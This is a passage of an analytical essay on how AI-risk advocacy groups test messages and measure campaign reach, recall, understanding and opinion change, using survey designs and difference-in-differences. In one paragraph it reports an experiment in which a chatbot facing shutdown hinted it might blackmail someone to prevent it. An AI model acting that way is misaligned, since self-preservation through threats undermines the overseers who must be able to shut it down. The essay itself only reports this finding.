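Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people see AI as part of an economy and a technology industry that already make their lives less secure, rather than as a separate problem. In *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion based on focus groups and a survey, Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, says of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." A message about jobs or children builds on a complaint that people like her already have, but a message about superintelligence has to introduce a new one.

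Google searches offer some support. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and that year's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine. But people may have searched for the term because it was in the headlines, and there is no evidence that they went on to contact anyone.

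Supporters of this approach also think that laws against present harms can reduce future ones. If the public demands protection for teenagers who use chatbots, legislators might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against more dangerous systems. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British precedent. Molly Russell died after seeing harmful content on Instagram, her father campaigned about it, and the Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than the content she had seen. This is a single success, chosen in hindsight. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could equally produce only age limits on chatbots.

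The forum post also compares a demonstration with a petition. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest demonstration up to then, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The numbers are not comparable, because signing takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. The Pennsylvanians also had one project to stop and local officials who could stop it, so their success may be due more to efficacy than to campaigning on present rather than future harms.

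The post cites the Seismic Foundation as finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who also cite Seismic's survey, describe that concern as steady at around 60 percent, so the reported drop also needs checking before anyone repeats it. The two figures probably come from different questions, in which case the drop may not be real.

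### The case for stating extinction plainly

People who want to talk openly about extinction often think campaigners' own hesitation is part of the problem. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment and treat the danger as shameful to mention, but are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. Testing written sentences cannot check this, because it leaves out the speaker's manner.

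Advocates of the extinction message can also point to results with politicians. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which opposes leading with extinction in public campaigns, credits ControlAI's team of three with using the argument to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Unlike someone who sees one sentence in an online survey, a parliamentarian in a meeting can ask how the danger would arise and get an answer.

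Extinction messages may suffer more than others from being short. People can understand "AI could take your job" without an explanation, but "AI could cause human extinction" raises several questions at once. People's estimates of the risk rose when they were given longer explanations, both in the Oxford dissertation and in Kestin and Soares' survey of a Harvard audience. But neither study compared extinction with jobs or children, so we can't tell whether a longer explanation would close the gap in willingness to act.

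Voters who worry about jobs will probably ask for laws about jobs. The plan in Blue Rose's example video would guarantee incomes, health care and housing, but nothing in it would slow the development of superintelligence or make it safer. A group that wants a treaty could use that video to persuade voters about jobs without getting any closer to a treaty.

On present evidence, a group that wants many people to support some kind of AI regulation should lead with present harms. A group that wants informed concern about extinction has to explain that risk, and if it hides its aim, it could be accused of bait and switch. Many groups want both. They could randomly assign people to read a leaflet about jobs, one about extinction, one that moves from jobs to extinction, or one on an unrelated topic. They should then ask about two policies, such as help for displaced workers and a ban on superintelligence,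 because only support for the ban would show that concern had spread from jobs to extinction.

### Do tests from before the summer of 2026 still hold?

Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, the Social Change Lab trial and the Blue Rose experiments all took place before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, when most people knew of loss of control only from films. Trippenbach and colleagues think this unfamiliarity partly explains why extinction tested poorly. They argue that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and that nothing in human experience resembles an AI takeover.

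If they are right about that, the break-in should have made their ranking out of date. If people instead reject talk of extinction because they can't bear reminders of death, the break-in should have made little difference. Repeating the survey with the same 18 messages would help show which explanation is correct and which message to use. It would need a question about whether people had heard of the break-in, because many had not.

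A new ranking could still mislead because MaxDiff scores are relative. If the events of 2026 made messages about jobs and extinction equally more compelling, their ranks would not change. The extinction message could remain last yet persuade many more people than it did in 2025. Only a trial with a control group could detect that increase, and it would have to be compared with an earlier trial that used the same wording.

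Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports dial tests run after the break-in. Participants found catastrophic risks more convincing after hearing about the break-in, but the tests were too small and too loosely controlled to be conclusive. A proper trial should test loss of control and extinction in separate messages, because the break-in makes loss of control easier to imagine than extinction.

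More recent research has tried to make distant risks vivid without waiting for an incident. *The As-If Machine* (October 2026) had people write a story with an AI system about how a harmful policy future would affect their own lives. In two experiments, this made distant risks feel closer than reading a fixed story did. But the personal stories sometimes left the institutions and policies behind the harm vague. That would be a serious weakness in a campaign, since people who imagine losing their own jobs in detail may think about retraining before legislation.

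The method could also manipulate readers, though the researchers think that helping to write the story lowers this risk without removing it. An invented account of a reader's own future could make an unlikely event feel certain, so a campaign that used one would have to say clearly that it was fiction and how uncertain the underlying risk is.

### Who delivers the warning

The same sentence may have a different effect when a chief executive, a professor or a neighbour says it. Executives of AI companies know the technology well, but much of the public distrusts them. In Seismic's survey of five countries, 42 percent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. Blue Rose Research found that only 26 percent of Americans trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say AI will not cause widespread job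 losses.

These figures concern general trust and reassuring statements. A warning could work differently, because a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to speak against its own interest. In a 1966 experiment, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, but not when he argued for giving them less.

Critics of the AI companies reply that such warnings serve the companies' interests. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, which may impress investors and customers. Fear could also lead to rules that are too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source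 AI.

An executive's warning about AI can be both good marketing and true, but viewers who see it as marketing will no longer think he is speaking against his own interest. Conservatives in the first round of the Engagious tests found the executives' warnings unconvincing. They may have suspected a sales pitch, disliked those particular men, or found the danger far-fetched. A campaign can avoid part of the problem by quoting what a company has admitted about a specific incident, which readers can compare with accounts from the victim and outside investigators.

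Researchers who have left a company, such as Jacob Coxon, no longer have the same reason to promote its products. Academics without ties to the industry are another option, although viewers may know nothing about them. The forum post *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes a British organisation modelled on Climate Outreach, which turns audience research into free, neutral material and trains trusted people to use it. The post presents its guesses as predictions to check. In the political advertising experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the type of speaker did not reliably predict which advertisements worked, so a campaign shouldn't assume that the right messenger will make up for a weak message.

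Tests often don't separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the words. When Engagious dropped the executives, it also replaced their opinions with an account of the break-in. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American research group, took the names off quotations about AI before testing them, so that people could judge only the words. To measure the speaker's effect as well, a campaign could show one group a warning with no name, a second the same warning attributed to an AI executive who really said it, and a third and fourth the same warning from a former employee and an independent scientist who had both agreed to endorse it. With about 1,570 people in each group, it could reliably detect a five-point difference in support for a bill. It should also ask participants why they think the speaker gave the warning, to find out how many regard it as marketing.

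## Measuring exposure, recall and understanding

A message that persuades people in a paid survey still has to reach people who are busy with other things. Once a campaign is running, its sponsor can look up views and clicks within hours at almost no cost. To learn what the audience remembered and understood, the sponsor has to run a survey, which takes longer and may show that people remembered or understood little.

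### Views, subscribers and clicks

View counts alone can lead donors to overestimate how attentive an audience was. YouTube counts a view whenever a short video starts to play, even if the person scrolls past after a second. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI risk on TikTok, gave figures for his most popular one in the discussion below Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). The clip had 1.4 million views, of which about 217,000 (15.5 percent) lasted to the end, and he gained 11,000 followers.

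Watch time, the total minutes people spent on a video, is harder to inflate because viewers who leave at once add almost nothing. But it doesn't distinguish one person who watched for ten minutes from ten people who watched for one, or show whether they were paying attention.

View counts can establish exposure, as ControlAI's work with YouTubers shows. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, all the videos on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. A single paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, got 1.8 million. ControlAI counts 14 such videos in 2025, with creators who have over 20 million subscribers in total. The two-hundredfold difference between one paid video and the group's own channel is too large to blame on careless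 viewers, so paying creators clearly increased the group's exposure.

The view counts don't measure what people took away from the videos. Green told the newspaper that he takes several views of AI seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". So his regular viewers may have heard ControlAI's warning on one channel and his doubts about it on another.

Changing a video's title can also change how many people watch it. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an experiment where a chatbot, faced with a shutdown, hinted that it might blackmail someone to prevent it. Hardly anyone watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a reference to a detail in the research paper. The video then got 10 million views, but anyone who saw only the title may now believe that a chatbot has killed someone.

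Subscriber counts are weaker evidence of exposure than views. On 3 October 2026 a group of creators launched Team Human with support from the Center for AI Safety. They ask people to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown in AI development through international agreements. Their website, *#TeamHuman*, advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total. Mark Rober, who makes science videos, accounts for 83.1 million of them. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that these are subscriptions, not separate people or signatures. If two channels have 10 million subscribers each and share 4 million, they have 16 million different subscribers between them, and most of those will miss any given video.

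Some of the 300 million subscribers may follow creators who published no video. The Center for AI Safety counts more than 60 creators and reports that many of them published videos, which suggests that others only signed. Its press release, issued five days after the launch, gives the number of subscribers but not the number of views or signatures.

We would learn more from signatures, because a person has to type a name and an email address, but we still wouldn't know what the signers think the danger is. The creators gave different reasons for signing. Joseph's Machines mentioned the Hugging Face break-in, Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos was worried about misinformation. All three support the slowdown, but only the first reason concerns losing control of AI.

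Clicks show that a headline or picture made someone curious. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, a small American non-profit, advertises explanations of extinction risk on Reddit. It reports in its proposal on the funding site Manifund that 3 to 5 percent of people who see its advertisements click, at about 10 cents a click. At that rate, $700 buys about 7,000 visits, but some of those visitors will leave before finishing the first paragraph.

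The fund also ran nonsensical advertisements on Twitter to find out how much of the response there was noise, and concluded that much of it was. More groups should run this test. If 1 percent of people click on a nonsensical advertisement and 4 percent click on a real one, only about three of those four percentage points reflect interest in the message.

### The price of a viewer-minute

Abramovitch and Chen wanted donors to be able to compare AI safety channels in the way that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, compares health charities. They proposed this measure:

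quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) / cost

Qa is the quality of the audience. An average person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and people with more influence or more relevant skills count for more. Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who explains AI safety. Qm measures how closely the message matches the one the evaluator most wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who cares most about getting viewers to change careers, and half as much about a pause, would give a Qm of 0.5 to a video calling for a pause.

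For Miles' own channel, for example, Abramovitch multiplied each video's views by its length, assumed that people watched a third of each video, and added up the results to get 31.6 million viewer-minutes. He put the cost at $1 million ($100,000 a year for ten years), which gives 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar. He set Qa at 12 because almost everyone he asked to name an AI safety YouTuber thought of Miles first, and a few said they worked in the field partly because of Miles. Qf is 1 by definition. Commenters refer to a total quality weight of 12, so Qm must also have been 1. Multiplying 31.6 by 12 gives about 379 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

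Miles then supplied his own figures of 46.4 million minutes watched and only about $300,000 received in grants. He also thought his videos for another channel, Computerphile, should count. He estimated that these added 74.8 million minutes, excluding the earliest videos. The table keeps the quality weight at 12 throughout.

| Figures used | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Per dollar | Per dollar, quality-adjusted |
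|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| Miles' watch time | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| Miles' watch time, grants only | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 1,856 |
| The same, with Computerphile | 121.2 million | $300,000 | 404 | 4,849 |

The last result is almost thirteen times the first. Much of the gap depends on what counts as a cost. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid work. A donor judging which past grants achieved the most might prefer the smaller cost figure, but one who expects to pay a new creator a salary needs the larger one.

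Exposure also depends on how much of each video people watch. Abramovitch used creators' own data where he had them and otherwise assumed 33 percent. Trazzi replied that viewers watched only about 12 percent of his most popular podcasts, or about 7 minutes of an hour-long episode instead of 20.

The quality weights leave even more room for disagreement. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a total weight of 0.2, and Trazzi gave it 2.7. Trazzi stood to benefit from a high score, but he could point to high advertising rates on his channel and to viewers who had gone on to work in AI safety. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people which YouTubers they knew. Most were asked at a venue and a social event in San Francisco that attract people interested in AI. Their answers are useful for finding future researchers, but they are weak evidence of a channel's effect on undecided voters.

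For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen calculated that a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, and that promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about the same. Paying people an average global wage to watch would buy 10. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video, and the Super Bowl figure assumes that all 120 million people watched the whole advertisement. Abramovitch's estimate for Miles is four times the Super Bowl figure before quality adjustment and sixteen times after it, with the Super Bowl audience given a weight of 3, so most of Miles' advantage comes from a judgement about who his viewers are.

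Several readers objected that the measure counts how much people watch rather than whether it changes them. One compared it to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. A person who watches a 40-minute film and learns nothing adds 40 times as much to the total as one who watches for a minute and comes to understand the argument.

Abramovitch did not answer that objection directly. In a related exchange about video length, he called viewer-minutes an imperfect "proxy for engagement" and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video shorter than a minute. He said he really wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. Longer videos may well produce more of these, but that has to be measured. Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first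 with 217 views per dollar, while Miles' channel got 7.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi argued for counting the actions viewers take. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video devoted entirely to getting viewers to email their representatives with a tool from ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 per hundred views. ControlAI also worked with the animation channel Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views. At 2.5 emails per hundred views, that video would have produced 35,000. Trazzi gives no actual figure but believes, from talking to people at both organisations, that it produced far fewer emails than the Siliconversations video.

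If he is right, a group that wanted emails would have chosen the wrong video by comparing viewer-minutes. But emails per view favours videos that do little except ask for emails, and it would not capture a career change that a viewer of the longer film might make years later.

### Ratings from people who chose to respond

The AI Safety and Governance Fund also runs a chatbot that explains why AI might threaten humanity. After a conversation, the fund asks users how helpful the chatbot was, from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The average rating is 4.46 and the median is 5. The fund concludes that users moved nearly halfway towards having their minds completely changed.

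The ratings don't support that conclusion. The scale measures helpfulness at the low end and persuasion at the high end. A user who agreed with the chatbot from the start and found its explanations useful might choose 8 without having changed her mind. A user who became more sceptical has no way to report it, because the lowest score is zero. An indifferent user might pick the middle of the scale, which is also the median rating.

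Answering was also optional, and the fund's website doesn't give the number or share of users who did. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot and 100 leave ratings that average 4.46. If the other 900 would have given it 1, the average across all users would be 1.35. People who lose interest or get annoyed are probably more likely to close the page before rating the chatbot, so the ratings may come mostly from satisfied users.

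When he planned the project, the fund's founder, Mikhail Samin, wrote on Manifund that surveys of visitors would not be very informative "due to selection effects". According to the proposal, the fund also doesn't know how much people change their minds in the long term.

A better survey would invite a random tenth of users before the conversation starts and pay them to answer questions before and after it, even if they leave the chatbot early. It would use a scale that can record people becoming less worried as well as more, and would ask them to explain the argument in their own words. The ratings still have a limited use. If one version of the chatbot scores much lower than another, for instance, the fund has a reason to read the lower-scoring version's conversations.

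### What people remember

None of the campaign material described above reports how many people remembered a message or could explain it. Campaigns may have measured this without publishing the results. Other fields have well-established methods for measuring recall and understanding, and an AI group could add them to an ordinary opinion survey.

Unaided recall comes first in the questionnaire, because later questions give away the answer. The interviewer asks, "What advertisements or videos about AI have you seen in the past month, if any?" Few people can name a campaign without help, so this question misses many who saw it. For aided recall, the interviewer describes the message, for example as a video in which a YouTuber talks about signing a statement on AI, and asks whether the person has seen it.

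People asked whether they have seen a campaign video can easily say yes by mistake. Confirmed recall requires them to give a detail the interviewer hasn't mentioned. Someone who says that the statement asked governments to slow AI down has probably seen a Team Human video, while someone who says it was "about AI being bad" may be guessing. Confirmed recall tends to undercount viewers, since some will have forgotten what the video asked for.

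AI campaigns particularly need this check because people hear about AI from so many sources. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention after Jacob Coxon's post of 9 September went viral. The Team Human campaign launched less than four weeks later. If a pollster had asked people in October whether they had recently seen a warning about AI, many would have said yes because of the news. People could also recognise the campaign's name from elsewhere, since *Team Human* is the title of a podcast and a 2019 book by the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff.

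Recognition is easier than recall. Researchers show people a still or a short clip from the campaign and ask whether they have seen it before. They can also show everyone an advertisement that has never run, to find out how many people wrongly say they have seen it.

Suppose 45 percent of people claim to have seen the real advertisement and 15 percent the invented one. Subtracting 15 from 45 would correct too much, because people who really saw the advertisement are not making a false claim. Only those who did not recognise it can do that:

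share who claim = true share + (1 − true share) × false-claim rate

Rearranging this gives:

true share = (0.45 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.35

Among 1,000 people, about 353 recognise the real advertisement. Another 97, or 15 percent of the other 647, claim to have seen it, which brings the total who said yes to 450. With a sample of that size, the estimate of 35 percent has a margin of error of roughly four points.

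The correction matters most for small campaigns. If 20 percent of respondents claim to have seen the real advertisement and 15 percent claim to have seen the invented one, true recognition is about 6 percent. A group that reported 20 percent would make its audience look more than three times as large as it was.

This calculation assumes that people who have not seen the real advertisement claim to have seen it as often as people claim to have seen the invented one. It also assumes that everyone who recognises the real one says so. The first assumption fails if the real advertisement resembles something in the news and the invented one doesn't. For example, if 25 percent of people who had not seen the real advertisement said they had, true recognition would be 27 percent instead of 35.

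The invented advertisement should therefore have the same subject, length and style as the real one, and a similar speaker. Two or three invented advertisements are safer than one, which might happen to look familiar. Their claims about AI should be accurate, and the researchers should tell participants at the end which advertisements were invented.

A group can also survey people just before the real advertisement launches and show it to them. Anyone who claims to have seen it already must be mistaken, so the survey measures the false-claim rate for that advertisement. But the rate may rise during the campaign if AI is in the news more often.

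A campaign with more than 60 creators has too many videos to show each person. The survey could show each respondent five videos chosen at random and one invented video, and ask which of the creators they follow. This would measure how well people remember a typical video. Estimating how many people saw at least one video would be harder, because the same people may follow several creators.

### Testing what people understood

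People can watch a video to the end and remember it a month later, yet still be wrong about what it claimed. A viewer of Spartz's video who remembers the word "murder" but not that it came from an experiment would count as a success in a recall survey.

In another example from the Center for AI Safety's press release, the finalists of a songwriting contest about AI performed in Oakland on 3 October. One of the organisers said afterwards that an audience who had never read an AI safety report "understood exactly what's at stake". They may have, but he doesn't mention asking them. The winning song was about what people lose when machines make art, and the third-placed one was about building something we can no longer control, so listeners could have left with quite different ideas of what was at stake.

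ControlAI claims in its *2025 Impact report* that it helps hundreds of thousands of people understand the risks of superintelligence. A short test given to a random sample of viewers could establish this, but counting viewers or messages to legislators cannot.

The questions below would suit the rewritten leaflet about a state bill on AI safety tests, if the leaflet also introduced the word "superintelligence". The group randomly gives each person either that leaflet or one about recycling. Everyone answers the first four questions, and only readers of the AI leaflet answer the other four.

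| Question | Answer that scores a point |
|---|---|
| 1. "What do AI researchers mean by superintelligence?" (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks; any kind of AI; a robot with feelings; don't know) | The first option |
| 2. "How could very advanced AI come to cause human extinction?" (Open answer) | People lose control of a highly capable system, and it does something that could kill everyone |
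| 3. "What do experts disagree about when they discuss this danger?" (Open answer) | How likely it is, or whether companies can build such systems at all |
| 4. "Can anyone reliably calculate the chance that AI will cause human extinction?" (Yes, it is over 50 percent; yes, it is under 1 percent; no; don't know) | "No" |
| 5. "What was the leaflet's main warning?" (Open answer) | We could lose control of AI systems more capable than people |
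| 6. "According to the leaflet, what would the bill do?" (Ban advanced AI; let inspectors test the most powerful systems and block any that fail; pay workers who lose their jobs; don't know) | The second option |
| 7. "According to the leaflet, would the bill remove the danger?" (Yes; no; don't know) | "No" |
| 8. "Did the leaflet claim that most AI researchers expect everyone to die?" (Yes; no; don't know) | "No" |

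The first question mentions researchers because President Trump has used the term more broadly, so "any kind of AI" would otherwise be a defensible answer. The eighth is about a claim that the leaflet never made but a frightened reader might infer. If many readers answer "yes", the leaflet has misled them.

Each correct answer scores one point, and "don't know" scores nothing. Two people should mark the open answers separately, without knowing who read which leaflet, using examples agreed in advance. For the second question, "It's cleverer than us, we can't switch it off, and it might release a virus" earns the point. "The robots take over" does not, because it doesn't explain how that could happen. Markers shouldn't withhold a point for plain language or bad spelling.

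The group can also use the answers to find what is missing from its message. The leaflet warns that we could lose control of AI and that everyone could die, but doesn't explain how one could lead to the other. Many readers would probably fail the second question for that reason, and adding a sentence or two of explanation might help.

A total out of eight can be misleading. A reader could score six while believing that all experts agree and that extinction is more than 50 percent likely. A campaign that aims at informed concern would do better to count people as understanding the danger only if they answer the first four questions correctly. Few people could do this by guessing, since two of the four are open-ended. Answers to the other questions then show what went wrong with the leaflet.

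The timing of a comprehension test affects what it measures. If people can look back at a campaign leaflet while they answer, the test measures whether they can follow it. If a different random group answers a week later without the leaflet, the test also measures what they retained. Low scores in both groups mean the text is unclear. If only the later group scores low, readers followed the leaflet but forgot it, and repetition may help.

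### Telling informed concern from alarm

To tell informed concern from alarm, the group has to look at people's understanding and worry together. It should ask how worried people are about AI causing human extinction before it asks the knowledge questions, because a quiz about extinction could make them more worried. The worry question should mention extinction specifically, because a general question about AI would also include people who fear for their jobs.

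Suppose 500 people read the AI leaflet and 500 read the one about recycling, with these invented results:

| | AI leaflet | Recycling leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and worry (informed concern) | 75 (15%) | 40 (8%) |
| Understand but don't worry | 55 (11%) | 30 (6%) |
| Worry without understanding (alarm) | 250 (50%) | 200 (40%) |
| Neither understand nor worry | 120 (24%) | 230 (46%) |

The share of people who were worried rose from 48 to 65 percent, but informed concern accounts for only 7 of those 17 points and alarm for the other 10. A group that measured only worry would miss this difference and consider the leaflet a success. The share who understand the danger also rose, from 14 to 26 percent, but the leaflet still frightened more people than it informed. The group should improve the explanation before it prints more copies.

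Some people in the third row may have good reasons for their worry that they find hard to put into words, and a stricter marker would move people out of the first row. The group should therefore publish its marking rules with the results, so that others can check whether the success was due to a generous pass mark.

The group can then calculate the cost of each additional person who understands the danger, which is more useful than the cost of a viewer-minute. If each leaflet costs 50 cents to print and deliver, and one recipient in five reads it, each reader costs $2.50. A hundred readers cost $250 and include 12 more people who understand the danger than a hundred readers of the recycling leaflet would, so each additional person costs about $21. Seven of the 12 also worry about the danger, so each additional person who both understands and worries costs about $36. Readers at home will probably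 read less carefully than people in a survey, so the true cost is likely to be higher. The group could calculate the same figure for a YouTube video and find out whether an hour of watching taught people more than a page of text.

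## Measuring changes in opinion and action

Campaigners may know how many people saw and understood their advertisements without knowing whether the campaign changed what anyone thinks or does. To find out, they have to estimate what the same people would have thought without the campaign. In a paid survey experiment, a control group provides that estimate. When advertisements run on television, campaigners have to arrange the comparison themselves, preferably before the first one airs.

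### The "Protect What's Human" campaign

The Future of Life Institute launched "Protect What's Human" on 9 February 2026. The institute could spend up to $8 million on the campaign, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). The North Carolina news site Cardinal & Pine reports spending of $1.2 million in that state on television, streaming and online advertisements.

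The two main advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show carpenters, farmers, and parents with their children. In *Protect what's human*, Combs quotes a narrator who asks whether the next generation will "be able to think for themselves". One of the advertisements ends with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

Accounts of the campaign's aim differ. According to Cardinal & Pine, the Future of Life Institute wanted to convince state lawmakers that they were running out of time to regulate AI. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* describes voters as the target. The institute's own newsletter, *DoW vs. Anthropic*, refers to engaging as many Americans as possible on how AI will affect their livelihoods, families and communities. None of the three gives a number or a date, so an evaluator would first have to ask the institute what would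 count as success.

The institute doesn't seem to have published an evaluation. The headlines of Future of Life Institute newsletters up to November mention no results from the campaign. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February about the institute's principles for AI. The poll was national and took place after the launch, so it cannot show whether opinion changed in the five states.

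Questions that most people already agree with are poor measures of a campaign's effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that 83 percent of people agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. A campaign could raise that figure only by persuading some of the remaining 17 percent, who are probably the hardest to persuade. An evaluator needs to ask questions that divide people more evenly, or measure actions that few people have yet taken.

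### Comparing people who remember the campaign with people who don't

The cheapest way to evaluate a campaign is to run a single survey afterward and compare people who remember the advertisements with people who don't. This comparison is badly misleading because people who already worry about AI are more likely to notice a warning about it.

Comparing people who remember an advertisement with people who don't can show an effect that doesn't exist. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 400 worry about AI, and an advertisement changes nobody's mind. Half of the worried people remember it (200), but only a quarter of the others do (150). Of the 350 people who remember the advertisement, 57 percent are worried, compared with 31 percent of the 650 who don't. An evaluator could mistake this 26-point gap for the advertisement's effect, but it arises only because worried people were more likely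 to remember the advertisement.

Evaluators often adjust for age, education and party, which removes part of the problem. But people who match on all three can still differ in how much they care about AI, and that difference matters most here. The comparison can also make the campaign look weaker than it was, because people who absorbed the message but forgot where they heard it count as unexposed.

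False recall also makes a campaign's reach harder to measure, because people may confuse its advertisements with others that used similar words. Marketing Brew's *Amid growing AI distrust, humanity takes a front seat in advertising* describes an Anthropic advertisement from the summer in which a voice asks, "What if we started to be more human again?" Etsy and other companies also advertised the human touch.

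### Before-and-after surveys and panels

A better design is to interview one sample of a state's adults before the campaign and another afterwards. Researchers then compare everyone in the first sample with everyone in the second, so it doesn't matter who noticed the advertisements. But this design can't separate the campaign's effects from other changes between the two surveys.

Opinion can change a good deal in that time. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. If opinion in the state had merely followed the national trend, the institute would have measured a gain of about six points even if its campaign had no effect. Such a shift can happen even when opinion looked stable at the start of a campaign. In the week after the launch, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent expected fewer jobs,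 with no significant change since September 2025.

Interviewing the same people both times (a panel) measures change more precisely, because the two samples cannot differ by chance. With 1,000 different people in each survey and opinion split about evenly, the estimated change has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the same 1,000 people answer twice and their two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points. Panels can also show who changed. A net gain of three points might mean that five people in a hundred became worried and two stopped worrying.

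Panels have their own faults. People who find AI boring are more likely to skip the second interview, which leaves a more interested sample. The first interview may also make people pay more attention to advertisements about AI.

Even in a panel, which surveys the same people more than once, comparing those who remember a campaign with those who don't can give a misleading estimate of its effect. In Gallup's survey, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce jobs rose 13 points in a year, more than twice the rise among all adults. If young people also see more online advertising, those who remember the campaign will have changed their views more than those who don't, even if the campaign persuaded no one.

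### Comparison states

To separate the campaign from everything else that happened, an evaluator can survey states where it didn't run. Here are invented results for the share of adults who want their state to require safety tests for AI, from surveys in January and July:

| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised states | 40% | 49% | +9 points |
| Comparison states | 41% | 47% | +6 points |
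| Difference | −1 point | +2 points | **+3 points** |

Support rose nine points in the states where the advertisements ran and six points in the states where they didn't. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an estimated effect of three points. A before-and-after study of only the states with advertisements would have attributed all nine points to the campaign. Comparing the two groups only in July would have given an estimate of two points, because the states with advertisements started one point behind.

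This calculation assumes that, without the campaign, support would have risen equally in both groups of states, even if they started at different levels. This can't be proved, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign, but earlier surveys can make it more or less believable. If surveys the previous July had found 39 percent support in the advertised states and 41 percent in the comparison states, the advertised states were already gaining a point on the others every six months. Had that continued, the campaign's effect would be only two points.

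The institute's choice of states makes the assumption doubtful. Hardin wrote that several of the five were considering new AI laws, and the institute told AFP, whose report TAG24 carried, that AI was already affecting their economies. Debates about a bill and news of local layoffs could both raise support for regulation without any advertising. Comparison states should therefore have similar bills under consideration, a similar mix of jobs and similar politics to the states where the ads ran. Kentucky votes solidly Republican and Maine leans Democratic, so one set of comparison states would not suit both.

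The advertisements could also reach people in the comparison states. The Future of Life Institute calls the campaign "a national ad campaign", people share videos across state lines, and newspapers everywhere can write about the launch. If this exposure raised support in the comparison states by one point, the true effect in the advertised states was four points, not the estimated three.

Even if the states matched perfectly, the invented result would be inconclusive with surveys of ordinary size. If each of the four percentages came from 1,000 separate interviews, the three-point estimate would have a margin of error of about six points. Reliably detecting a three-point effect would take about 8,500 interviews for each percentage, or 34,000 in total, before allowing for similarities among people in the same state.

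### Why five states give few comparisons

People in one state share a governor, local newspapers and employers, and their opinions partly move together. A thousand interviews in Iowa therefore tell us less about the campaign than a thousand interviews spread across the country. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people interviewed in each place, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation that is between places rather than between people in the same place. For difference-in-differences, the relevant variation is in how much people's opinions changed. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the number of independent interviews that would be equally informative. The table assumes an ICC of 0.01.

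| Places | Interviews in each | Total interviews | Design effect | Equivalent independent interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states | 1,000 | 5,000 | 11.0 | 455 |
| 5 states | 10,000 | 50,000 | 101.0 | 495 |
| 100 media markets | 50 | 5,000 | 1.5 | 3,356 |

Conducting ten times as many interviews in the same five states adds almost no information, because interviewing more Iowans doesn't show how Iowa would have changed without the campaign. Spreading the original 5,000 interviews over 100 places makes them about seven times as informative. Even with an intraclass correlation (ICC) as low as 0.002, 5,000 interviews in five states would provide only as much information as about 1,670 independent interviews.

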